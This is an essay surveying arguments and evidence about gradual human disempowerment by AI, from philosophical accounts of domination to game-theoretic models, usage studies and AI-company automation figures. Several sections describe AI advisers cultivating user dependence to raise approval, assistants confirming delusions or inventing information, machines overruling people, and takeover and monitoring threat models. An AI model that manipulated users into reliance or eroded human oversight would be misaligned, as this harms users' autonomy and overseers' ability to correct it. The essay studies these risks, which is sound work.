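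Pettit's account applies only if the machines are agents. He holds that an obstacle in nature can leave someone unable to do something, but only another agent can dominate them. If Samuel was right that machines have no will, living under them would be more like living in a harsh climate than under a master. The machines would dominate nobody, though the people who built them might. The definition of control also covers machines that are not agents. Patients who get no care are in the same position whether the machines chose to neglect them or broke down.

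In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) objects that anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist, because God could interfere in anyone's life and nobody could remove God from power. Luck suggests that believers, and others who would like God to exist, should reject the premise that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilization that might one day rival it. A machine that could never act against people's interests would not stop the attacks, and Luck thinks the future would plainly be better with a machine that could overrule people and did stop them.

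His example shows that being dominated could sometimes be worth it, but not that it would leave people free. It also relies on a machine that overrules people only when it is right to do so. People would have to recognise such a machine before giving it power, because they could not correct a mistake afterwards. Luck himself is not very confident that a friendly machine would be of the right kind.

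### Gorillas and wards

Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans, a more capable species, than on the gorillas themselves, and that humanity's fate could likewise come to depend on machines. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined that gorillas had accidentally created humans, and supposed that the gorillas would now regret it.

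People are not hostile to gorillas. Some people clear the forests where gorillas live and others set up reserves to protect them, but gorillas have no say in either. They are in the same position as the patients whose objections change nothing. Gorillas have good years and bad ones, but the good years do not give them any control.

Unlike gorillas, though, people would have designed the species their fate depended on. Russell considers this a large advantage and proposes machines whose only purpose is to realise human values but which are never certain what those values are. Such a machine would let people switch it off, because it would treat their wish to do so as evidence that it was about to do something they did not want. Human objections would therefore affect what the machine did, but only as long as it continued to treat them as evidence.

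In *When Autonomy Breaks*, the legal scholar Joshua Krook (2025) compares this dependence to guardianship. Under a conservatorship, an American form of guardianship, a judge decides that an adult cannot manage their own affairs and appoints somebody to make decisions for them. Krook imagines machines doing this to the whole human race. He assumes that the machines are perfectly aligned and make better decisions than people do. People could then either decide for themselves and be worse off, or obey and give up their autonomy. In one of his examples, a car programmed to prevent harm refuses to drive its owner to a best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. The owner no longer makes that decision, though the refusal may well be sensible.

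Krook's main example is the singer Britney Spears, who was under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, her work and her daily schedule, although she was well enough to tour the world. In June 2021 she told a judge that she wanted her life back, and the court ended the conservatorship later that year.

The Spears case shows how a competent adult can experience decisions that others say are for her own good. Her situation differs from total machine decision-making because a court had appointed her guardian, so she could appeal to a judge who could release her. If machines made every consequential decision, they would also decide the appeals.

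### Markets, states and firms

Someone might object that people have depended for centuries on systems they don't control. Nobody controls the world economy. A careful worker can lose her job in a recession, a government can start a war that most of its citizens oppose, and a large firm can outlast everyone who founded it. If people can live with these institutions, perhaps they can also live with machines that make all the decisions.

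Writers on gradual disempowerment reply that these institutions still need people. An army needs soldiers, a firm needs workers and customers, and a government needs officials to carry out its orders and taxpayers to fund it. A single worker may have little power in the labor market, but when enough people strike, desert or refuse to pay, even a powerful institution has to give way or collapse. If machines did all the work, including that of soldiers and officials, people would have nothing left to withhold.

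The reply identifies a real difference, but it can make the past sound better than it was. Slaveholders needed their slaves' labor, but the slaves were not free, because refusing to work brought violence. Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can act together and survive the response. Even so, losing that power would make things worse. Many political scientists think governments funded by oil revenue are less accountable to their citizens than governments that have to tax them, although the evidence is disputed. Machines that did all the work would give governments a similar independence from their citizens, on a much larger scale.

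### Losing control for a time, or for good

The tables show people's position at one moment, not how long it lasts. Patients under anaesthetic cannot overrule their surgeon, but they agreed to this beforehand and will wake up in a few hours.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve the term "permanent human disempowerment" for cases in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and has permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. They state explicitly that dependence, temporary delegation and temporary interruptions of control are not enough. People can keep meaningful influence without supervising every action or understanding every component, as long as they can still challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which machines act.

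Human fate could come to depend on machines gradually. The process would begin with drift, and then the institutions through which people could challenge the machines' decisions would weaken until there was no realistic way to restore them. Each step needs its own evidence. People might keep their formal authority throughout, and might even be numerous and prosperous, without having any effective influence.

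Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to separate people's present position from their prospects. H measures people's effective influence at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1. Q is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss once a hazardous process is under way. Suppose one country lets machines run its administration for twenty years but keeps training officials who could take over. Its H might be 0.2 and its Q 0.95. Another country, where people still make most decisions but no longer train successors, might have an H of 0.7 and a Q of 0.3. These figures are invented, and there is no agreed way to measure either quantity. But a survey of how many decisions people make today would rank the second country higher, even though its prospects are worse.

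A low Q does not show that the loss has already happened. This sets a high standard of proof, because people living under machines could rarely be sure that they would never be able to regain control. The standard suits a claim about the whole future of humanity, but it does not make temporary loss harmless. If people regained control after a century, many would already have lived and died without it.

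### Would it be bad?

Kaczynski thought that people looked after by machines might well be happy but would be no better than domestic animals. Ole Martin Moen objects in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Kaczynski never defends the values behind such judgements. Kaczynski worries that modern lives depend on power plants that may fail, but not that earlier lives depended on rain that might not come. He also writes that people without modern technology can accept the risk of disease stoically. His only reason for thinking that modern people could not be equally stoical about their own troubles is that disease is part of nature and nobody's fault, whereas technology imposes its harms on people. Moen replies that this difference may matter for assigning blame, but it does not show whose life goes better.

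Pettit's account gives a better reason for treating rain and rulers differently: rain has no will, so it cannot dominate anyone. But it does not support Kaczynski's wish to return to pre-industrial life, because people had masters then too. Moen mentions tribes that oppressed their own members. Anyone who objects to domination has to object to it in a village as well as in a society run by machines.

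Krook holds that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy. He cites the "happy slave", a figure used to defend American slavery, and argues that a captive's happiness is never real. The defenders of slavery were certainly wrong, but that does not show that no reward could ever be enough. Parents whose child had a fatal disease that only machines could cure might accept a great deal of machine authority in return, and it would be hard to call them irrational. Sparrow, by contrast, allows that people might sometimes have reason to agree to become the machines' pets, provided the benefits were spectacular and people recognised the prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

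In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec described future machines as humanity's offspring and accepted that they would eventually take over from people, which he did not regard as a catastrophe. Parents do not usually think it a disaster that their children will one day run the world without them. But parents bring their children up and can usually expect them to share some of their values, while people alive during a machine takeover would have to live under their successors for the rest of their lives.

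Moravec's view also requires an account of what a successor must inherit. Sienicki and Sienicki count human extinction as a catastrophe because they assume it would end humanity's prospects, and they note that anyone who accepts that successors could carry on those prospects has to define continuity. Machines that kept making discoveries and caring for one another might qualify, though it is much harder to see how machines that filled the world with bottles would.

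## Would people hand over their decisions without choosing to?

Kaczynski's conclusion applies only once machines make all of people's decisions. He expected people to reach that point gradually, without anyone wanting to give up control. Four things have to happen for them to get there this way.

### Four links

For people to drift into total machine decision-making, they first have to keep delegating because the results are better. That requires someone to compare results, and the person who delegates has to gain from the improvement. A bank can count its bad loans within a few years, but a ministry choosing between two school reforms may wait twenty years for results, and its officials may still disagree about which were good. Drift should therefore be fastest where success can be measured quickly. Elsewhere it may stall, unless people trust a machine because of its record in other fields.

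For people to lose control this way, delegation must also make society too complex for them to understand. It might not, since a machine could also simplify a tax code or explain a supply chain. But firms may use machines to do things that would be unmanageable without them, such as changing every price in a shop each hour, and their competitors may need machines to respond. The philosopher Adam Bales mentions this possibility in passing in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a paper about machines seizing power. He would count it as a form of disempowerment if AI made the world so complex that people struggled to understand and shape it.

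The third link is that human skills and institutions weaken. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this might happen in government. Once machines allocate budgets quickly, officials start to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they skip it. Experts on long-term risks leave or spend their time on emergencies. Rebuilding their departments would take years of spending, and they would have to compete for money with each new crisis and with machines that already do the work. Elections continue and ministers keep their formal powers, but they no longer have the expertise to challenge the machines' recommendations.

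In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls too far to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. Sahoo chose the equations and used no data from a real government, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. Governments pay for abilities they rarely use, such as army reserves and fire brigades. Sahoo proposes a similar remedy, constitutionally protected budgets for institutions that deal with long-term problems.

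Finally, taking decisions back has to become too difficult. Suppose a ministry employs 100 officials who could take over from its machines, and lets two go each year. Every cut saves money and makes no visible difference, because 98 officials could do the job about as well as 100. After fifty years none are left, although no minister decided to abolish the reserve. Setting a minimum of 60 officials in the first year would have prevented this at a modest cost.

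A chain of four links is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each link had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the chance of all four holding would be 0.8^4, or about 41 percent. These figures are only an illustration, and the links also affect one another. For example, officials who have lost their skills have another reason to delegate, which weakens their skills further.

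### Pressure from competitors

Better results may explain why people delegate willingly, but some people will see the danger and hesitate. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that competition would pressure them to delegate anyway. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI when the paper was written. In the process they call erosion of control, firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that accept it. AI systems write emails at first, then run projects, departments and supply chains too large for any person to manage. Firms then need more AI to keep up with the speed of these systems. People lose the skills to take over again, and stopping the machines would cut off their livelihoods.

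This closely matches Kaczynski's account, including the series of small, sensible decisions. Hendrycks and his co-authors add pressure from rivals and extend it to armies, arguing that a government that removed AI from its defenses would be outmatched by one that kept it. They offer no measurements, but a small game shows that the reasoning is sound under certain conditions.

Two firms use machines to make decisions, and each can keep human review or drop it. If both keep it, each earns 10. If only one drops it, that firm saves time and money and takes customers from the other, so it earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both drop it, neither gains customers and both suffer from unchecked mistakes, so each earns 8. The table gives one firm's earnings.

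| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | 10 | 4 |
| Firm drops review | 14 | 8 |

Dropping review raises a firm's earnings from 10 to 14 if its rival keeps review, and from 4 to 8 if its rival drops it. Each firm therefore earns more by dropping review whatever the other does. Both drop it and earn 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The firms end up in a market without review, which neither of them chose, because each decided only whether to drop its own.

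If a law forced both firms to keep review, each would earn 10, so both have reason to support it. The law has to bind both, because if it bound only one, that firm would earn 4 while its rival earned 14.

Liability works by changing what firms earn. Suppose a firm without review expects to pay 5 a year in compensation for its mistakes. It then earns 9 instead of 14 if its rival keeps review, and 3 instead of 8 if its rival does not. A firm that keeps review earns 10 and 4 respectively, so keeping review is now better in both cases. Any expected payment above 4 has this effect, because a firm gains 4 by dropping review.

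But liability preserves review only if the courts make firms pay. Suppose a firm without review has a one in ten chance each year of a mistake that costs its customers 100. Full compensation would cost the firm 10 a year on average, more than enough to make review worth keeping. If customers could prove the firm's fault in only three cases out of ten, it would pay 3 a year on average, and both firms would drop review again. Liability can also discourage people from overruling the machine. If courts came to treat its judgement as the normal standard of care, a doctor who wrongly overruled it might face a lawsuit that a doctor who followed it would avoid.

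The firms might both keep review without a law if they compete every year. Each could keep review as long as the other does, and drop it permanently if the other ever drops it. A firm that drops review first would then gain 4 once but lose 2 in every later year, since it would earn 8 instead of 10. Keeping review is worthwhile if the firm values next year's earnings at least two-thirds as much as this year's. But each firm has to be able to see whether the other is really reviewing decisions, and this is easy to fake, because a reviewer who approves every decision without reading it looks much like a careful one from outside.

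The game also assumes that both firms are worse off without review. If the machines became so good that each firm earned 12 when both dropped review, neither would want a law against dropping it. This is closer to the case Kaczynski had in mind, where people delegate because the results are better. Any harm would fall on society as a whole, as people lost the ability to take decisions back, and the firms' earnings would not reflect it.

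No court can enforce the rule between countries. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments would keep to a voluntary halt, because armies want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. They propose that states deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. This might work against one large project to build a superintelligent machine, but it would do little about erosion of control, which happens in thousands of offices at once and has no single target. They also advise states to compete by adopting AI in their economies and armed forces, which adds to the pressure to hand over decisions, although they want people to keep meaningful control of military command.

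### Institutions that no longer need people

The fullest modern account of drift is *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025 by Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, and five co-authors. The paper begins with two reasons that large institutions serve people. One is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions have needed human labor and thought to function. If machines supply these more cheaply, that need goes away, and deliberate steering alone may not be strong enough to keep institutions serving people.

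Firms pay wages because they need workers. Workers spend those wages on what they want, so firms produce it, even if no employer cares about their welfare. Once machines do the work, most people have little to sell and so less to spend. Firms then produce more for whoever still has money, which may include other firms buying land and electricity for more machines.

Governments would likewise lose much of their reason to give citizens a say once machines supplied their revenue and security. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could give governments far more influence over what citizens believe, making it harder for citizens to organise.

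Culture also depends on people, because stories, customs and beliefs spread from person to person. A custom that ruined everyone who followed it would tend to disappear along with its followers. This check is slow and brutal, but it has ruled out some of the worst customs. If machines wrote most of what people read and kept many of them company, ideas could spread because they held attention or suited a machine's operator, whether or not they were good for people.

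When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it faster in others. Suppose wages collapse and voters ask the government to raise taxes on machine-run firms and share out the money. This could repair the economic damage, but the government now gets most of its revenue from those firms, so officials listen to them first. The firms also fund the media, which publish machine-written articles claiming that redistribution would ruin the country. Voters give up, and wages stay low.

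The same connections among the three areas could work in people's favor. A government that acted early, while it still relied on its citizens, could give each of them a lasting share in the machines' earnings. Citizens could then use that income to pay for independent media and political campaigns that keep the government responsive. Which way the connections work therefore depends on whether people act before they lose the means to do so.

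Kaczynski thought people would lose control because the decisions became too complex for them. But in *Gradual Disempowerment*, people could understand exactly what was happening and still lack the power to change it, much like the people in Hans Moravec's prediction whom robot industries price out of the market. Machines that explained every decision in plain language would partly answer Kaczynski, but they would not make anyone need human workers. Guaranteed incomes would help with the economic problem, but people would be no better able to check the machines' decisions.

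Kulveit and his co-authors think the loss would be global and permanent, and could plausibly lead to human extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to flourish. They think making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the loss, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

### Owners and voters

Readers challenged this conclusion in the comments on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. One thought the mechanisms in *Gradual Disempowerment* would more likely concentrate power in a few people than take it from everyone. He argued that companies run by AI would still have shareholders. Many shareholders today hardly know what their companies do, yet they receive the profits and spend them as they like. He asked how they would lose that purchasing power, and why no politician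 would win an election by pointing out that people were starving while the country built monuments to its machines.

He expected full disempowerment only if one of three conditions failed. The first was that AI systems were honest enough that developers could stop them from lying or tampering with measurements. The second was that societies refused AI systems strong rights, such as the right to own property, until they were confident the systems were aligned. The third was that there was no prospect of a world war that people might think worth fighting even if it could destroy humanity. One of the paper's authors largely accepted these conditions but thought serious disempowerment could happen without any of them failing completely, and expected the condition about AI rights to weaken first.

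The point about shareholders is strong, and anyone who argues that people would lose control has to explain how owners would lose their property. One possible explanation is that property depends on courts and police. If a government needed neither the owners' taxes nor their cooperation, it could ignore their claims, and machines that ran the courts could do the same. But that further claim needs its own evidence. Even if shareholders kept control, people who own no shares would still lose their influence, to a few thousand investors instead of to machines.

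Another commenter put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy at about 40 percent. That figure cannot settle their disagreement because it combines the two outcomes that the first commenter wanted to separate. The first commenter asked for a concrete story, even a caricature, in which each step is plausible and power ends up with machines that no person agrees with. That is a fair request because readers can find gaps much more easily in a particular story than in a set of general tendencies.

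### Would aligned machines warn people?

People do not want to lose control of their future. If AI systems did what their users wanted, people could ask them where current trends were leading and, if the answer was bad, what to do about it. The systems could also help people negotiate agreements they had never managed to reach unaided. Several commenters on *Gradual Disempowerment* found this persuasive. They doubted that aligned AI would let disempowerment continue, provided alignment did not make the systems much more expensive or less capable, and they worried more about particular people using AI to seize power. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another commenter argued that corrigible AI, which roughly means AI that lets people correct it, would prevent gradual disempowerment. Researchers disagree about the precise meaning of "corrigible".

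A warning would only partly help the two firms. Even if each had an aligned AI adviser that explained the game perfectly, the best advice it could give its own firm would still be to drop review, because that earns more whatever the rival does. The adviser could also recommend campaigning for a law that binds both firms, and help draft it. Aligned AI would therefore remove ignorance as a cause of drift and might make agreements easier to reach, but firms would still have an incentive to go along with drift until an agreement existed. Being able to correct a machine has the same limit, since a firm that can restore review at any time still earns less by doing so alone.

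People may also not want to hear the warning. One commenter proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI system that satisfies foolish preferences does not make its users wise. Many people would rather not question their beliefs or disturb a comfortable arrangement, and a system that lets them avoid this gives them what they want, even if they later regret the result. Developers could instead build systems that favored what people would want after careful thought. But because those systems would steer people toward wiser choices, people would have less control over them, and any mistake in the developers' idea of wisdom would be harder to correct.

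According to an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, raised in the same discussion, people could keep most of their influence over the future even if not everyone took good advice about the long term. Suppose unaligned machines hold 1 percent of the world's resources and people hold 99 percent. If the machines spend everything on shaping the future and people spend only a tenth of what they have, the machines get 1 part in 10.9 of the influence, or about 9 percent. People lose some influence through inattention, but they lose it only once and keep most of what they had. By the same reasoning, the result is much worse if only 1 percent of people take good advice, because those people might retain about a hundredth of the influence that humanity as a whole could have had.

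### Can a society refuse?

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid objected to Bill Joy's essay soon after it came out. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they accepted that new technologies, especially ones that can copy themselves, pose serious problems. But they thought that people who make prophecies about technology look only at the technology, so its path seems unavoidable, and overlook how society changes that path.

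*A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* uses the example of nuclear power in the 1950s. Industrial reactors were barely past the design stage when enthusiasts predicted a small one in every home, which would end the power monopolies and empty the cities. Pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Neither happened. Electricity companies went on running large plants, and some countries later decided to close theirs.

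This is good evidence against the view that drift is inevitable, but the comparison has limits. A home reactor would have been expensive and dangerous, and people already had electricity from the grid. Drift concerns machines that work better than the alternative, so people would lack the most common reason for refusing a technology. People also find it easier to unite against a danger they can picture, such as a reactor accident, than against a slow loss of skill in government offices.

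Society can also adapt to a technology in ways that make it harder to give up. When cars became common, planners built suburbs that people could reach only by car, shops moved to the edge of town and many tram lines closed. Voters and buyers influenced each of these changes. Many people now cannot get to work without a car, although nobody asked them whether they wanted to depend on one. Brown and Duguid are right that society shapes technology, but people may still become dependent on the technology they helped shape.

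People might also keep the decisions they care about most, such as whom to marry, how to bring up their children and whether to go to war. This seems likely for many private decisions. But a society could keep all of these and still let machines run its credit, energy and food supplies, which determine what options people have. In Sahoo's account of government, elected representatives vote on every measure but merely ratify what machines recommend. How much control people keep would then depend on how freely they could depart from the advice.

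### An adviser that can only talk

Adam Oberman, a mathematician at McGill University, studied this question in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (August 2026), using a model of one person and one machine. The machine can only give advice, and the person is always free to ignore it. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later she follows every turn and could not find the way alone. Her goals have not changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling the machine.

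In the model, r is the share of the user's behavior that follows the advice, from 0 to 1. In each round the machine can simply answer, or it can send a message that also encourages dependence, perhaps by flattering the user. Oberman calls the second option cultivating. It changes reliance according to the rule

next r = r + g(1 − r) − d·r,

where g is the strength of the encouragement and d is the rate at which reliance fades. With g at 0.01, no fading and r at 0.2, one such message adds 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. The closer r is to 1, the less there is left to gain.

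The machine optimizes for the user's approval. In Oberman's main example, a plain answer earns 1 + r, where r is the extra approval from a user who already defers to the machine and so questions its answers less and rates them higher. A message that cultivates this deference is slightly less useful and earns 0.9 + r. It therefore lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises it by up to 0.01 in every later round. Approval in each round counts for 95 percent as much as the same approval one round earlier.

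Whether a machine gains approval overall by cultivating reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. In a session of 15 rounds, a message that cultivates reliance in the first round raises later approval by about 0.097, which is less than the approval it sacrifices. In a session of 16 rounds the gain is about 0.102, enough for a machine that maximises approval to start cultivating reliance. If the conversation never ends, the same formulas imply that the machine continues until the user follows its advice about 47 percent of the time, then stops because further gains would be too small. A machine that gives more weight to the future, weighting each round at 99 percent of the one before, continues until the figure is about 90 percent. The machine does not need power as a goal to do this, because reliance raises approval.

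Oberman measures a user's power by what the user can guarantee herself whatever the machine advises, which is close to the definition of human control used for the hospitals. In the example, the user values a hard task but not its easy alternative, and the machine recommends the easy one. Acting alone, she would do the hard task every time. At 47 percent reliance, she can count on doing it in only 53 percent of rounds. Her guarantee would fall by the same amount if the machine always recommended what she would have done anyway. She would then lose nothing in practice, but she could not resist if the machine changed its advice.

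Suppose an inspector confirms before launch that the user ignores the machine, and that no message can shift her behavior by more than her current reliance on it allows. Every later message passes the same test, because the limit rises with her reliance. Oberman's main result is a proof that no safety check of this kind can usefully limit the eventual loss unless it accounts for how long the relationship will last.

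Two other safeguards work better. A cap that the conversation cannot change, such as a rule that the user makes most decisions without advice, limits how much of her guarantee she can lose. Wiping the machine's memory and returning the user to her original independence after short sessions removes the reason to cultivate her dependence. Neither safeguard undoes the effects of advice she has already followed, and both also limit good advice and useful continuity.

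The model leaves out the possibility that the user learns from the advice or uses it to make a better plan of her own. She either follows it or does what she would have done without it. Her reliance grows with encouragement regardless of the quality of the advice, whereas a real user might stop listening after a few bad routes. The machine benefits from encouraging reliance only if reliance raises approval. However, Oberman also leaves out changes in what the user wants and the loss of her own skills, both of which could make her position worse.

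The results are also limited to one user and one adviser. In a whole society, people would have to set and enforce the cap, and Oberman points out that they would be using the machines too.

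## How many decisions have people handed over so far?

In Oberman's invented example, an adviser gained approval by making its user rely on it more. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

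### Conversations with an assistant

The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are wrong, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI model might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above nature when she cares more about nature. It might also write a public comment for her that misstates her view.

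A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They graded each conversation on a scale that starts at "none".

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude lets a minor error pass | Claude supports a doubtful belief | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information |
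| Value judgments | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion | Claude regularly decides what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude |
| Actions | The user asks for direction on small matters | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential for distorted beliefs. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the rate was about one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions, while mild cases occurred in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

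Some transcripts showed that harm had followed. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users had adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or filed documents as a result. In another 0.018 percent, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

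Claude models also did the grading. A small model discarded conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest. In a test, more than 95 percent of the larger model's grades fell within one level of a human's grade. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since "moderate" counts as agreement when a person chose "severe".

Users can give Claude a thumbs up or down, and conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but below average when they had acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. The higher ratings fit Oberman's assumption that users who defer to a machine rate it more highly.

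Developers often train models with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. If it favored the same answers as the users, training would push Claude toward encouraging deference. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. They had one of Anthropic's preference models choose among up to 32 answers to each prompt, and its choices did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

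To look for a trend, the researchers graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward those subjects cannot explain all of the increase. But the kind of people who leave ratings, and their reasons for doing so, may have changed. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rated conversations have such potential and 500 are complaints about Claude's mistakes. If a better model prevents 300 of those complaints, the same 20 conversations rise from 2 percent of the total to almost 3 percent, although nobody has become more dependent.

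The study covers one company's consumers and looks at each conversation separately, so it could not track whether anyone's reliance grew from month to month. It also leaves out much of what Kaczynski described. The directors of the bank could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values while losing the ability to take lending back. Sharma and colleagues do not count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars does not count as disempowered if he has satellite navigation. People could therefore be delegating a great deal even though the study found low rates of disempowerment. Software development showed very little disempowerment, for example, yet programmers at AI companies have handed over more of their work than almost anyone else.

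### Inside the AI companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its own systems by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. One employee quoted in the paper had written no code for about five months. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

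An AI that writes code doesn't necessarily decide what to build. Anthropic describes a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

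Anthropic also has some evidence about judgment. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It preferred the choice made by the best model of November 2025 in 51 percent of cases, and the choice made by the best model of April 2026 in 64 percent. Claude is improving on this test, but the results cannot show that it has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when they had gone wrong.

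In September 2026 the company published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the research group Epoch AI devised. It runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At level 3 AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above.

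Anthropic made these measurements itself, from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models as raters. It says Claude is not fully autonomous in any area it measured. The jump in six months also depends on where the raters draw the line between close direction and supervision. If much of the work was just below that line in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of it across.

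Outsiders can check little of this. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing data comes from tests of what AI models can do, which may not match how companies use them. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor key figures.

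OpenAI's figures suggest that people still do a good deal of the work. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The successes therefore include tasks that the agents would not have finished alone. This is still consistent with Anthropic's index, because a machine may lead the work even when a supervisor steps in halfway.

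Machines also do much of the checking. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August, and an automatic monitor examined each action before it took effect. According to Mint, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000. A second system examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. People review more than those 50, because engineers also see the work they supervise, but nobody could read most of what 30,000 agents do.

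### Firms and markets

Few firms have gone this far. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. The 20 percent figure does not distinguish between firms that use AI to translate letters and firms that let it set prices.

The best-known figures on AI agents come from companies that profit from AI. McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises businesses on adopting AI, surveyed almost 2,000 people in mid-2025. It found that 23 percent worked for organizations that were expanding their use of agents in at least one part of the business. No more than 10 percent reported this for any single function, such as marketing or manufacturing. These shares may be too high because respondents were describing their own employers. However, agents have improved a good deal since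 then, and more firms are probably using them now.

Anthropic's data on its customers give a rough idea of how far people let Claude work alone. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that people collaborated with Claude in 57 percent of uses and had it perform the task directly in 43 percent. Anthropic later again put collaboration at just over half of consumer conversations, so these two reports do not show consumers steadily handing over more. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reported that nearly eight in ten interactions were automated among businesses that connect Claude to their own software. But firms mostly build such connections to automate something, so the figure does not mean that machines make eight in ten business decisions.

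Financial markets went through a similar change much earlier. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange requires traders to mark each order as manual or automated. Richard Haynes and John Roberts, economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, used these marks in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (2015). They found that between late 2012 and late 2014, an automated order was on at least one side of almost 80 percent of trading volume in currency futures and about 60 percent in stock-index futures. The share with automated orders on both sides was smaller.

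Trading programs decide whether to buy or sell in the next fraction of a second, and at what price. People decide which markets a program trades in and how much money it may risk. In the flash crash of 2010, the programs' trades had large effects before people could revise those choices. Many trading programs follow fairly simple rules, so people can lose control of moment-to-moment decisions to machines that are not very intelligent.

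### Governments

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement and said it would keep corruption out of government contracts. Until then, Diella had helped citizens navigate a government website. It received the title before the power to make decisions about contracts, which Rama said would pass to it step by step. The official decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

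The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that an AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. The system gives ministers analysis and advice, but they still make the decisions. If they began approving whatever it recommended, the arrangement would be much like the government Sahoo described.

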